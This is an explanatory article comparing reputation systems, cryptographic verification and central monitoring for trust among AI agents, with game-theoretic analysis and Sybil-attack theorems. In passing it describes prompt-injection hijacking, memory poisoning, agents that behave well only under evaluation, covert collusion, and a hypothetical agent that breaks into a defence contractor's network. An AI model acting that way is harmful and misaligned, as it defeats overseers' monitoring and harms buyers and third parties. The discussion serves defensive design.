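# Securing populations of AI agents: reputation, cryptographic proof and central monitoring compared

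## The problem of trusting an unknown agent

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by making plans, calling software tools and acting on other computer systems with little human direction. An agent population, or agent society, is a group of many agents that have different owners and interact without a common controller. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it. The operator can at any time replace the agent or change its configuration, which is the model, instructions, tools, memory and surrounding code that determine its behaviour.

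*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) defines a multi-agent system as two or more autonomous agents that make their own decisions, may hold private information, and affect one another through messages or a shared environment. A team of agents that a company builds for one task is also a multi-agent system, but the company's engineers can read every log and switch the whole team off, whereas nobody has that access and control over an agent population.

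Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* that nobody can assume that all agents in an open network share an identity provider, audit mechanism, reputation system or payment infrastructure. Different companies build the agents and host them on different platforms, and agents join and leave as their operators like. Work also passes along chains of agents, so one agent's output becomes another's instructions or its reason to make a payment.

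Some of this is already in commercial use. Huawei's phone assistant Celia hands tasks to agents inside other companies' apps, and Tencent's WeChat is among the first large apps to take part, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) cites a marketplace that reports 69,000 bots, 165 million transactions and $50 million in volume, or about 30 cents a transaction. The marketplace's figures are self-reported, and Kroehl's company, MolTrust, builds trust infrastructure for agents, so the figures are better evidence that such trade exists than of its size.

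### What the protocols provide

Three open protocols handle the mechanics of tool use, delegation and payment. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how an agent uses a tool or a data source. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, standardises how one agent finds another and delegates work to it. x402, which Coinbase created, lets a program pay for something inside an ordinary web request. The Linux Foundation (2026) opened a body to maintain x402 in July, with 40 members including Visa, Mastercard, Google and Stripe.

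Under A2A, an agent publishes a card at a fixed web address with its name, its skills and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card, sends a request and usually receives a task number, which it can use to follow the job until it succeeds or fails. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that the protocol assumes little else is visible and that the other agent's model, tools, memory and plans stay hidden. Payment over x402 also requires little information. The seller's server answers a request with the web status code 402 ("Payment Required") and its terms. The buyer repeats the request with a signed payment attached, and the server checks and settles the payment and returns the goods. According to Cloudflare's documentation, the buyer needs only a crypto wallet, with no account or credentials.

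None of this gives a buyer evidence that a seller is worth hiring. An agent card is the seller's description of itself, and the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that it is unclear who would vouch for its accuracy. A2A specifies how to sign a card so that outsiders cannot alter it unnoticed. But Ghumare adds that a valid signature shows only that the card has not been altered, and the buyer must still decide whether the organisation behind the key deserves the work. The A2A project's sample code includes a warning to treat every agent outside the developer's direct control as potentially untrusted.

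MCP has the same gap for tools. A tool can carry a label such as "read-only", but the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog describes these labels as hints, which clients must distrust unless they already trust the server. The trade site Stablecoin Insider notes that x402 leaves out refunds and disputes. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) concludes that existing protocols address communication but not trust. It then studies ERC-8004, a 2025 Ethereum standard meant to fill that gap with public registries for agent identity, reputation and validation.

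### A twenty-dollar job

Suppose a buyer agent needs a background report on a supplier and finds a seller agent by its card. The two have never dealt with each other, and neither operator has heard of the other. The seller charges $20, and the buyer pays first. An honest seller spends $16 on computing and data, delivers a sound report and makes a $4 profit. A dishonest seller delivers a worthless report that costs it nothing to produce and keeps the whole $20.

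Whether the buyer notices depends on the job. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) classifies tasks partly by how easily the results can be verified. A buyer can run purchased code against tests or pass a mathematical proof through a checker, so it hardly matters who did the work. With open-ended research, the buyer needs either a seller it has good grounds to trust or expensive oversight. The supplier report is this kind of research. To catch an invented court case in it, the buyer would have to redo part of the work it paid for.

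An agent can also deliver junk when its operator is honest. Language models sometimes make up facts and state them confidently. They can also mistake text they read for instructions, so a hostile web page may hijack an honest operator's agent mid-job (prompt injection). The buyer loses the same $20 in each case, but the remedies differ. The threat of punishment may deter a cheat, but it does much less to improve a seller whose operator already wants it to do well.

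### Trust and reputation

Here, trust is the buyer's decision to rely on this seller for this job. Reputation is a shared record of the seller's past conduct, or a score computed from that record. Tomašev and colleagues describe reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, and trust as a private threshold that each delegator sets according to the context. They also define trust as the delegator's degree of belief that the agent can do the task as intended and within its constraints. These two definitions of trust describe parts of one decision, in which the buyer forms a belief, partly from the seller's reputation, and relies on the seller if that belief meets the threshold.

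Two buyers can read the same record and reasonably disagree about whether to hire the seller. A seller that has delivered 500 good $20 reports may be a fine choice for another one but a poor choice for a $20,000 acquisition study. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that an agent can inflate its record by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

A record must be attached to an identity, and open networks tend to make identities easy to create. In a Sybil attack, one party uses many fake identities to gain influence. The cheating seller's operator might open fifty buyer accounts and use them all to praise the last report. An operator can also drop an identity with a bad record and return under a new one, which is known as whitewashing. Theorems on fake identities show that there are limits to how well any scoring rule can counter either tactic.

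A subtler problem is that the agent behind an identity may change. An operator who replaces a strong model with a cheap one keeps the ratings the strong one earned. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) therefore argues that an agent's identity should tie together its operator, its model or software version, its permitted tasks and the evidence of its past behaviour, which a bare name or wallet address does not. Standards bodies have not yet settled the matter. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that working groups of the Internet Engineering Task Force were still discussing, at their latest meeting, the difference between the identity of a piece of software and that of one running copy.

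### Six grounds for trust

The buyer might go on other things besides reputation. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, distinguish six grounds on which one agent can rely on another. Applied to the supplier report, they look like this:

| Ground | What the buyer has to go on | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | A credential: a signed statement about the seller, for instance from an auditor, that anyone with the issuer's public key can check | The issuer may be careless or captured, and the credential can outlast the good behaviour |
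| Claim | The seller's own agent card | Nobody has checked it |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence of what the seller ran or did | Costly, and the task must have an exact specification |
| Stake | A deposit that the seller forfeits if someone establishes misconduct | Someone has to detect the fault, and the gain from cheating may exceed the deposit |
| Reputation | Ratings from earlier buyers | Fake or colluding raters, no help with newcomers, slow to register change |
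| Constraint | Technical limits on what the seller can reach | Limits the damage without making the report any better |

The "proof" category covers several kinds of evidence. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true (for example, that a computation ran correctly) without revealing anything else. An attestation is a signed report from secure hardware that identifies the code the hardware is running.

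Hu and Rong conclude that no single basis for trust is enough. They would let cheap, reversible tasks go ahead on claims and briefs, but require proofs and deposits as the possible harm grows. Reputation could influence which agent gets the job but should never replace a safety check. They base these conclusions on a comparison of protocol designs and older research on computational trust, and ran no trials of their own. The case against relying on reputation alone is still strong, because ratings fall only after an agent has caused harm, and an agent can behave well for months in order to betray a valuable client later.

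The preference for proof is harder to apply to the $20 job, because no one can specify exactly what counts as "a sound report on this supplier." The seller could prove that it ran a certain model on a certain request, and the report might still be worthless. Hu and Rong acknowledge that "proofs guarantee integrity, not alignment." They also grant that reputation can cover work where formal checking is impractical, which probably includes much of what people would want to pay an agent for.

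### Three ways to secure a population

The buyer's problem concerns one seller, but proposals for keeping a whole population of agents safe apply some of the same ideas on a larger scale. Decentralised reputation keeps a record of past conduct that no single party controls, and each buyer draws its own conclusions from it. Cryptographic verification proves who acted and which computation ran, so the buyer can ignore the seller's past. A central monitor is a single party that observes many agents and can restrict or remove them, much as an online marketplace bans a seller.

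Hu and Rong's six grounds do not match these approaches one to one. Stake can support either reputation or proof, provided that someone can establish fault. Briefs need an issuer, which acts as a small central authority. Hu and Rong also recommend monitoring, but it has no row in the table. Their grounds concern what one agent can know about another, while a monitor's main advantage is that it can observe many agents at once.

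In practice the approaches also overlap. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* observes that many ways of making reputation workable amount to setting up trusted authorities, which undermines the claim that reputation does without them. Tomašev and colleagues note that a central coordinator of delegated work has a global view of the tasks but is a single point of failure and may become a bottleneck.

### What a guarantee has to state

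A verifiable guarantee is a precise claim about behaviour that a third party can check without trusting whoever makes it. It specifies the adversary, the assumptions and who can check the claim. Calling an agent "trusted" or "secure" does not by itself make a definite claim.

The signature on an agent card guarantees only that nobody has changed the card since the holder of a certain key signed it. The adversary is anyone who can intercept or replace the card but does not have the key. The guarantee assumes that the signature scheme is sound, that the key has stayed secret and that the buyer has the right public key. Anyone with that public key can check the signature. By contrast, a badge that reads "4.9 stars, trusted seller" leaves out who might have tried to fake the rating and what would have to be true for the rating to predict anything.

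A guarantee can have all four parts and still be of little use if its claim is too weak. Three claims are easy to confuse: that a score follows correctly from the record, that an agent will behave well, and that a population will stay safe.

If the ratings and the formula are public, anyone can check the claim about the score by redoing the calculation, and so catch a scoring service that manipulates it. Kroehl's proposed protocol similarly lets any outsider recompute from published data whether the owner of a marketplace or consortium followed its own admission rules. The buyer still decides whom to deal with. Checking the calculation is useful, but a correctly computed score can be based on ratings from fifty fake buyers.

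The claim about the agent concerns the future, and it depends on assumptions that recomputation cannot establish. The ratings must have come from real customers. The configuration behind the identity must still be the one that earned those ratings, or one at least as good. The seller must also stand to lose more by cheating than it would gain, because a good reputation, as Hu and Rong put it, does not guarantee good behaviour when incentives flip. An outsider can check a mathematical argument that cheating is unprofitable under certain conditions, but it is much harder to find out whether those conditions hold for the seller of the supplier report.

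Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call security in multi-agent systems "non-compositional", meaning that individually safe agents can combine into an unsafe system. They point to covert collusion and cascading failures, and argue that an observer who reads every message may still be unable to tell collusion from innocent traffic. A population can also fail without bad intent. Suppose that a hundred honest sellers all run on the same model, so they all make the same error about a certain supplier. Every buyer gets a report written in good faith, a second opinion repeats the error, and the ratings stay high until the supplier fails.

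## Game theory: when a reputation keeps an agent honest

A bad rating hurts a seller only because later buyers read it and go elsewhere. A reputation therefore deters cheating only if the business the seller would lose is worth more than what it can steal today. Economists analyse this trade-off as a repeated game, in which a player faces the same choice repeatedly and others respond to what it did before.

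### The repeated $20 job

In the supplier report example, an honest seller makes a $4 profit per job and a dishonest one keeps the whole $20. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one dollar of profit from the next job. Software agents may get jobs minutes apart, so δ depends little on impatience and mostly on the risk that there will be no next job, either because the operator shuts down or because a better agent takes the market. If that risk is 5% after each job, δ is 0.95 and the seller can expect about 20 jobs in all.

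Suppose that every buyer sees how every past job turned out, and that nobody ever again hires a seller that has cheated. Honest work is then worth 4 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 4/(1 − δ) dollars, while cheating brings in $20 once. Honesty pays if

4/(1 − δ) ≥ 20, which means δ ≥ 0.8.

At δ = 0.8 the seller expects five jobs, and five profits of $4 equal one theft of $20.

At δ = 0.95, honest work is worth $80 to the seller, of which $4 comes from the present job and $76 from later ones. That $76 is the future value of its reputation, and it is all the seller stands to lose by cheating. This is enough to keep the seller honest on another $20 report, where cheating gains $16 more than honest work, but not on a $20,000 acquisition study, where cheating would gain far more than $76. The seller's 500 good reports do not affect this calculation. They may be some evidence of its competence to a buyer, but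 its incentive to stay honest comes only from future profits.

A good record also attracts more business, which can make cheating more tempting. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that handles more money as its record improves. The agent can earn a fee f on each dollar by staying honest, or take a share θ of the money and start again with almost no reputation. If a single job barely changes the record and the agent has put up no deposit, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting whenever θ is greater than f/(1 − β), where β is the discount factor. For the supplier report, θ is 1 and f is 0.2, so this happens when β is below 0.8, the same threshold as before. In the paper's numerical baseline, a cheat can take 70% of the money and an honest agent earns 6%, which raises the threshold to about 0.914. An agent that looks after clients' funds for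 a small fee is closer to this second case. A more tempted agent may still stay honest, but when β is below the threshold, buyers cannot count on a better record to make the agent safer.

### The price of a new name

Permanent exclusion does not work if the operator can simply open a new account. Suppose instead that a newcomer must first do k jobs that bring no profit and offer nothing to steal, such as easily checked tasks at cost price with payment on delivery. A cheat takes $20, works through the k empty jobs and is then back where it started, so cheating is worth 20 + δᵏ⁺¹ × 4/(1 − δ). Setting this against the value of honest work gives the condition

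1 + δ + … + δᵏ ≥ 5.

Because δ is less than 1, five terms always add up to less than 5. Even the most patient seller therefore needs a wait of at least five jobs (k = 5), and at δ = 0.95 a five-job wait is enough.

| δ | Jobs the seller can expect | Future profit at stake if exclusion is permanent | Empty jobs needed (k) | Future profit at stake if the cheat can return after k jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
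| 0.80 | 5 | $16 | No number is enough | – |
| 0.85 | 6.7 | $22.67 | 8 | $16.49 |
| 0.90 | 10 | $36 | 6 | $16.87 |
| 0.95 | 20 | $76 | 5 | $17.19 |
| 0.99 | 100 | $396 | 5 | $19.41 |

If sellers can replace their names, a seller at δ = 0.95 loses about $17 by cheating instead of $76, barely more than the $16 it gains. Buyers could protect larger jobs by making newcomers wait longer, but honest newcomers have to wait too, and a wait of five jobs without profit already costs each of them about $18.

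Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked whether a better convention could spare honest newcomers from distrust. In their model, players from a large population meet in random pairs, and each cooperates or defects. Both get 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but players can take a new name for free. Each round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players.

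If names are fixed, players can keep everyone cooperating by defecting against anyone who misbehaved in the previous round. If players can change names at will, a player can defect and return as a newcomer. In theory, people could still prevent this by agreeing that a single defection anywhere makes everyone defect forever. But one malicious player, or one person who hits the wrong key, would then end cooperation for everyone.

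Friedman and Resnick therefore assume that players occasionally make mistakes. Cooperation can then survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players who sometimes defect against them. They prove that in a large population with rare mistakes, no other equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone) does noticeably better. The average payoff falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the fraction of players who leave each round. The loss is about 5% if a tenth of the players leave each round and 11% if a fifth do.

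That loss is fairly small, partly because the temptation in the model is small. A defector gains one extra round's worth of cooperation, whereas an agent that cheats on the supplier report gains as much as it would from four honest jobs. The loss would be much larger in a market with high turnover and large temptations. It also depends on the form of the dues. When newcomers work at cost, buyers gain what the newcomers lose, but nobody benefits when newcomers have to start with tiny jobs. Friedman and Resnick find such slow starts less efficient for this reason.

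An entry fee can replace dues. At δ = 0.95, a seller that must pay about $17 for each new name has no reason to cheat on a $20 job. But a fee high enough to deter rich sellers from cheating may keep poor ones out.

Friedman and Resnick prefer "once-in-a-lifetime identifiers". An intermediary issues each person one name per marketplace, using a blind signature, which lets it certify the name without seeing it. People may still trade under other names, but everyone treats those with suspicion. The intermediary has to recognise a person who applies twice, so the scheme needs a small central authority and a way of telling people apart. Because the scheme limits names per person and one person can run any number of agents, the natural holder of the name in an agent population is the operator.

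### What buyers know

The calculations so far assume that buyers will hire an established seller and can see how each job went. In practice, a buyer may doubt both the seller and the evidence about its past work.

*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) studies a long-lived player who meets a series of opponents that each play once. The opponents believe there is some chance, however small, that this player always follows the strategy it would most like to commit to. The payoff from that strategy is called the Stackelberg payoff, which Manea's lecture slides, *Reputation*, define as the most the player can guarantee itself when opponents respond to its action in their own interest. Fudenberg and Levine prove that a sufficiently patient player gets nearly this much or more in every equilibrium. For the supplier-report seller, the Stackelberg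 payoff is the $4 a job it earns by being reliably honest.

The reason is that a player can surprise its opponents only a limited number of times. Suppose that buyers see a 1% chance that the seller is incorruptible, and that they trust it only if they think honest work is at least 50% likely. Each time they think it less likely than that and then observe honest work, Bayes' rule more than doubles their probability that the seller is incorruptible. Starting from 1%, that probability can double at most six times without passing 100%, so buyers trust the seller after at most six such surprises.

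But a buyer who refuses to hire the seller does not see how it behaves. Fudenberg and Levine note that their result needs modification when players do not move simultaneously, because different strategies may then look the same. This applies to the supplier report. An incorruptible seller and a dishonest one both have empty records until someone hires them, so patience alone does not get a new seller its first job.

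An established reputation also may not last. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) considers players who see only a noisy signal of what the long-lived player did. Buyers of supplier reports are in this position, because a report's accuracy is only a rough guide to how careful the supplier was. The paper proves that a player cannot permanently keep a reputation for behaviour that would not be an equilibrium if everyone knew what type of player it was.

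Their 2003 working paper explains why. After a long good record, one bad signal hardly changes anyone's opinion, so the seller loses almost nothing by skimping on one job. It skimps now and then, and over many jobs the lapses form a pattern that exposes it. With perfect monitoring, a single lapse would expose the seller, and fear of that could keep it honest indefinitely. This is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's result, which concerns the seller's average payoff as seen from the start, so a patient seller can still profit from a reputation for a long time before it fades.

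Cripps and colleagues suggest that lasting reputations need something that keeps renewing the uncertainty about a player, such as a chance that its type changes. Buyers then keep learning from recent results, so the seller has to keep performing well. For AI agents, an operator's ability to swap models can have this effect. It makes old ratings less informative, but if buyers know about it and give most weight to recent jobs, it can also stop the operator from relying on an old record while letting quality slip.

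Slow detection is a more practical worry. Suppose the seller can deliver several worthless reports before the first bad rating appears, and buyers then exclude it permanently. At δ = 0.95, four bad reports are worth about $74, less than the $80 from honest work, but five are worth about $90, so cheating is more profitable. An invented court case may go unnoticed for months, and an agent could complete thousands of jobs in that time.

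Buyers also have to look at the record. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) cites a condition that Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund published in 2005 for indirect reciprocity, in which people help someone because they have seen that person help others. If helping costs c and is worth b to the recipient, cooperation can last only if the probability q of knowing the recipient's reputation is greater than c/b.

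The condition can be derived from a simple case in which everyone helps all others except those they know to be selfish. In each round, a helper gains b from being helped and loses c by helping. A selfish player loses nothing, but gains b only when it meets one of the fraction 1 − q of players who do not know its reputation. Helping does better if b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to q > c/b.

The supplier report leads to nearly the same rule. If only a fraction q of buyers look up the record, a known cheat can keep cheating the rest, so honesty pays only if δq ≥ 0.8. For an extremely patient seller, q must be at least 16/20, the cost of honest work divided by the price. At δ = 0.95, just over 84% of buyers have to check. Software can look up a record on every purchase at almost no cost, so an agent market may meet this condition more easily than a human one.

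### Do language-model agents fit the theory?

These results concern a player that stays the same from one round to the next and responds to what it stands to lose. Hu and colleagues argue that language-model agents are not like this and that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to them. They draw eight preconditions for a working reputation system from economics, evolutionary biology and computer science. They think humans meet these preconditions because a person has a single body that persists, suffers and is hard to copy.

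| Precondition | Why reputation needs it | Why an agent may not meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | Old ratings must concern the party now on offer | The operator can replace any part behind the name |
| Behavioural continuity | Past conduct must help to predict future conduct | A new prompt or model can change conduct at once |
| Iteration | The same party must come back for more jobs | A different agent may turn up each time |
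| Memory | Both sides must retain what happened | The operator can wipe or edit the agent's memory |
| Observability | Others must see the conduct or hear about it | An agent may behave well only when under evaluation |
| Sensitivity to sanctions | A bad record must be costly enough to change conduct | Punishment leaves the model's weights as they were |
| Costly identity | A cheat must not get a clean slate for free | A fresh copy costs almost nothing |
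| Social learning | Others must learn from seeing a cheat punished | Each agent works from its own separate context |

Hu and colleagues trace these failures to four features of the agents. An agent is assembled from replaceable parts, and no single part defines its identity. Its character is easy to alter. One experiment they cite found that assigning a persona to a model could make its output up to six times as toxic. Its memory is detachable, and an attacker may be able to tamper with it. In another cited experiment, researchers used only ordinary queries to plant false memories in agents, with a 98.2% success rate. Finally, anyone with the files can run as many copies of an agent as they like.

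Asking the agent whether it has changed would provide little evidence. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes how an agent can keep giving a stable account of who it is while the identity that governs its behaviour drifts.

An agent's record can therefore be separated from the conduct that earned it, which Hu and colleagues call laundering. In "config-swap" laundering, the operator changes the configuration but keeps the ratings. This can happen without bad intent, since cloud providers routinely update models without telling anyone. "Clean-slate" laundering is whitewashing, made easier because the operator can start an identical agent in seconds. In "fork" laundering, someone copies a trusted agent, modifies it and relies on its resemblance to the original. Forking seems less dangerous than the other two, because a buyer who looks up the copy finds no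 ratings. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) also warns that cloned and model-swapped agents could evade reputation systems, and proposes an identity scheme that records who is liable for the agent.

An operator may also sell a well-rated identity. ERC-8004 represents each agent by a transferable token, so the agent's ratings can pass to a stranger along with the token. But Friedman and Resnick mention work by the economist Steven Tadelis in which the chance to sell a good name privately keeps a seller honest until it leaves the market. Without that chance, a seller that knows which job is its last has no reason to do it properly.

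Hu and colleagues compare the agents to people with dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has two or more distinct personality states. Courts have long disagreed about whom to hold responsible when one personality commits an offence. One approach treats each personality as a separate person, another treats the personalities as symptoms, and a third holds the body responsible regardless of which personality acted. Hu and colleagues see this disagreement as a bad sign for agents, which do not even have a shared body. But the third approach has a counterpart in a market, where buyers can hold the operator responsible for whatever runs under its name.

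### When the operator carries the reputation

Hu and colleagues anticipate this reply and several others, including the objection that corporations have reputations despite having no bodies. They answer that a corporation's reputation rests on people, since shareholders lose money, executives may face prosecution and employees lose their jobs. This is a fair description of corporations, but it weakens the paper's main conclusion. If a company's reputation can work because the people behind the company have something to lose, an agent's reputation can work because the people behind the agent do too.

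Another objection is that models are becoming safer and more stable. Hu and colleagues rightly reply that better training may steady an agent's character but does nothing to stop an operator from replacing or copying the agent. They also cite a proof that, for any behaviour a model has some chance of producing, some prompt will elicit it. This is less convincing, because a reputation is an estimate of how often things go wrong, and the existence of a harmful prompt does not show that the estimate is useless. The proof matters more if an attacker is looking for such a prompt, since a good record then makes the agent a more valuable target.

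The most important objection is that buyers and courts can hold the operator accountable. Hu and colleagues accept that this works for today's commercial services, which have identifiable operators. They argue that it works less well as agents delegate to other agents, because the human at the top takes the blame for events they barely understood or controlled. In the extreme case there is nobody to blame, for example when an abandoned agent keeps running or when other agents created the agent. They believe the web is moving in this direction, and cite software agents on blockchains that control their own wallets and reproduce. Those examples show that agents without operators are possible, but give little idea of how common they will be.

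For the repeated-game calculation to work, the party that chooses between honest work and cheating must also be the one that loses the future profits. The seller doesn't have to feel shame or pain, or be the same piece of software on every job. If the operator makes the choice and collects the money, most of the eight preconditions hold again. The operator persists when the model changes, remembers the last bad rating, loses income because of it and can watch what happens to its competitors. Replacing a good model with a cheap one is then much like a restaurant owner replacing a good chef with a bad one. The restaurant keeps its name and the food gets worse, but the owner still loses income when customers leave.

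So the argument in *Dissociative Identity* is strong against reputations that belong to a bare agent name or wallet address, and much weaker against reputations that belong to operators. Some of the problems it identifies still apply to operators. Buyers may not notice a drop in quality for a long time. An honest, careful operator can still have its agent hijacked. And a new operator name may be nearly as cheap as a new agent name, in which case the $76 at stake shrinks to $17 or less, whether the ratings are about agents or operators.

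An operator's reputation can also keep working when its agent delegates tasks to a chain of other agents. A general contractor loses business over bad plumbing even if a subcontractor did the work, so the contractor has a reason to choose subcontractors well. Blaming an operator for the failures of agents further down the chain can be unfair but still useful, as long as the operator can decide whom its agent hires or whether to deploy it. Cautious buyers can refuse to deal with agents that have no operator, at least for work where a failure would be expensive.

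Hu and colleagues would rather abandon reputation and instead restrict and monitor agents while they work, partly by cryptographically binding each agent's identity to a configuration. This could reveal that an agent's model has been swapped, which an operator's reputation cannot do. But an agent with an unchanged configuration can still produce a bad report, and someone still needs a reason to fix it.

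### A company that answers for the agent

In practice, an agent's operator can be hard to find. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user who asks an AI assistant to improve slow home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. One of these agents breaks into a defence contractor's network, and three months later the FBI arrives. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that gave the order.

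The three legal scholars and philosophers distinguish "thin" identity, which links an AI's action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which divides the AIs themselves into lasting units with coherent goals so that the law can give those units incentives directly. Thin identity resembles the rules that make banks identify their customers.

Arbel and colleagues think linking an agent to a human owner is necessary but insufficient. The owner may be abroad, bankrupt or dead. Even a solvent owner who takes reasonable care cannot predict or supervise every decision the agent makes, and constant supervision would defeat the purpose of having an agent. They compare relying on that link alone to a legal system that could punish Wal-Mart when an employee commits murder but could not punish the employee.

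To punish the AI itself, the law must target the right one. In one illustration, Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna always gets the blame. If Betty does not care about her sister, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If the twins share all their goals, both need to face punishment, or they will arrange for one to take the blame while the other carries on. AI copies could be in either position, and it is hard to tell which from outside.

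They propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose their identities. Each A-corp would have a unique digital certificate, and an action would legally count as the company's only if it carried that certificate. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass on limited permissions to other AIs.

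Disclosed ownership links an A-corp to a human, at least for its official actions. Thick identity depends on the A-corp's need for resources. AIs need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and an A-corp's managers would lose both if they shared control with an AI that had different goals, so they would choose and audit their subordinates carefully. Badly run A-corps would waste their resources and disappear, leaving companies that behave as if they had a single coherent set of goals. Such a company would try to avoid fines because they would leave it with less to spend on those goals.

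This is a prediction, and it depends on competition removing badly run A-corps before they do much harm. Arbel and colleagues also offer an online simulation where language models respond to changes in legal penalties. The simulation supports the claim that AIs can react to incentives, but not the much larger claim that groups of them will organise themselves into coherent companies.

According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), Argentina's government sent Congress a similar proposal on May 29, a bill to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents. Shruti Rajagopalan argues, in an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. She writes that for two thousand years the law has dealt with non-human legal persons, from Roman associations to Hindu idols and modern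 corporations, through human officeholders it can find, question, prosecute and replace. An A-corp would have human owners, but an AI would do the officeholder's job.

An A-corp's value to a buyer depends on what the company has to lose. If the seller of the supplier report were an A-corp, the buyer could sue it and the courts could seize its assets, so the company would risk those as well as its $76 in future profits. A company with no assets would give the buyer little extra protection. Its owner could also close it after a scandal and register another, and a registration fee of around $17 would discourage this for a $20 job but not for a $20,000 one. The public record of owners would be more useful, because buyers could count the failures of an owner's earlier companies against the new one.

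## Theorems on fake identities and manipulated scores

The repeated-game calculations assume that ratings come from real buyers, and a Sybil attack breaks that assumption. Since 2002, computer scientists have proved theorems about which defences against such attacks can work and what trade-offs they involve.

### Counting agents without a registrar

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked whether a computer on an open network can tell how many separate parties it is dealing with. The paper distinguishes an entity, which is an actual participant, from an identity, which is a lasting name such as a public key. Its model favors the defenders by assuming that every message arrives and that nobody can flood the network or break the encryption.

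Without an authority to vouch for them, two identities can show directly that they belong to different entities only by doing something that one entity could not do alone. For example, a gatekeeper might send every applicant a computational puzzle with a short deadline. The puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to solve in time, so an entity with ρ times that participant's resources can pass as ρ identities. If a laptop must be able to join, an operator with the computing power of 10,000 laptops can get 10,000 identities.

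The gatekeeper must also test everyone at once. Otherwise a single laptop can solve one puzzle after another and collect a new identity each time. Storage tests are a partial exception, because the gatekeeper can keep asking for random excerpts of a large file that each identity has to hold, but the file takes up most of every honest participant's disk for as long as the test lasts.

Letting accepted participants vouch for newcomers can help an attacker create more fake identities. If a newcomer needs 50 participants to vouch for it, an attacker with the resources of 51 laptops can pass the tests 50 times, then use those 50 identities to vouch for as many others as it likes. If honest participants run their tests at different times, even an attacker with one laptop can present a different identity to each group of 50. With 1,000 honest participants, it would end up with 20 accepted identities.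 A system that can survive a third of its identities being dishonest could then survive only one dishonest participant in 60.

Douceur concludes that participants can keep fakes out only if they all have nearly the same resources, test one another at the same time and require each identity to be vouched for by more participants than there are dishonest ones. Douceur calls these conditions unrealistic for a large network. They are even less realistic for an agent population, because its operators range from hobbyists to companies with data centres. Traupman mentions CAPTCHAs as a way to stop programs from registering hundreds of accounts, but CAPTCHAs are no use where the honest participants are programs too.

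For agents, the entity that matters is usually the operator. A thousand copies of an honest agent cause harm only when someone counts them as a thousand independent opinions. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) observes that no current standard guarantees that AI voters are distinct entities.

Some networks that seem to have no registrar depend on a hidden one. Douceur's example is a storage system that derived identities from internet addresses and so relied on the organisation that allocates those addresses. Agent cards similarly depend on the companies that register web domains. Those companies ensure that no two customers hold the same name, but they will sell many names to one customer.

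### Copying the whole network

A marketplace could accept that fake identities will get in and look for a scoring formula they cannot exploit. In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved that a large class of formulas cannot meet this standard.

They represent a population as a graph, with a point for each agent and an arrow from one agent to another that it trusts. The arrows can carry numbers for the amount of trust. A reputation function uses the graph to give each agent a score, and it is symmetric if the scores depend only on the arrows and their numbers, not on how the agents are labelled. A plain average of star ratings is symmetric, and so is PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages by the links between them.

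Take three honest agents, A, B and C. A and C trust B, and B trusts C. A fourth agent, M, belongs to an attacker, and nobody trusts it. Suppose the function ranks B first and M last. The attacker creates four fakes, A′, B′, C′ and M′, and copies the links between the originals, so A′ and C′ trust B′, and B′ trusts C′.

The population now has two identical halves with no links between them. Swapping every agent with its counterpart leaves the pattern of arrows unchanged, so a symmetric function must give B′ the same score as B. The attacker started with the lowest score and now owns an agent tied for the highest, without having deceived any honest agent.

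The same trick works on a network of any size, and a public ratings record contains everything the attacker needs to make the copy. Only trivial symmetric functions resist it, such as one that gives every agent the same score. The lecture slides *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) include a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric function can protect its ranking in every network, even if the attacker can add only one fake.

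Banning self-promotion doesn't solve the problem. ERC-8004's reputation registry blocks ratings from an agent's owner, but it can only compare account addresses, so the owner can rate the agent from a different one. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found that most reviewers on each blockchain it studied showed signs of being coordinated fakes.

### Scores that start from the buyer

In the example, A could easily choose between B and B′, because A has dealt with B and has never heard of B′. A score that starts from A's own links can use this difference. Such a score is asymmetric because it depends on who is asking. Cheng and Friedman proved that some asymmetric functions resist Sybil attacks.

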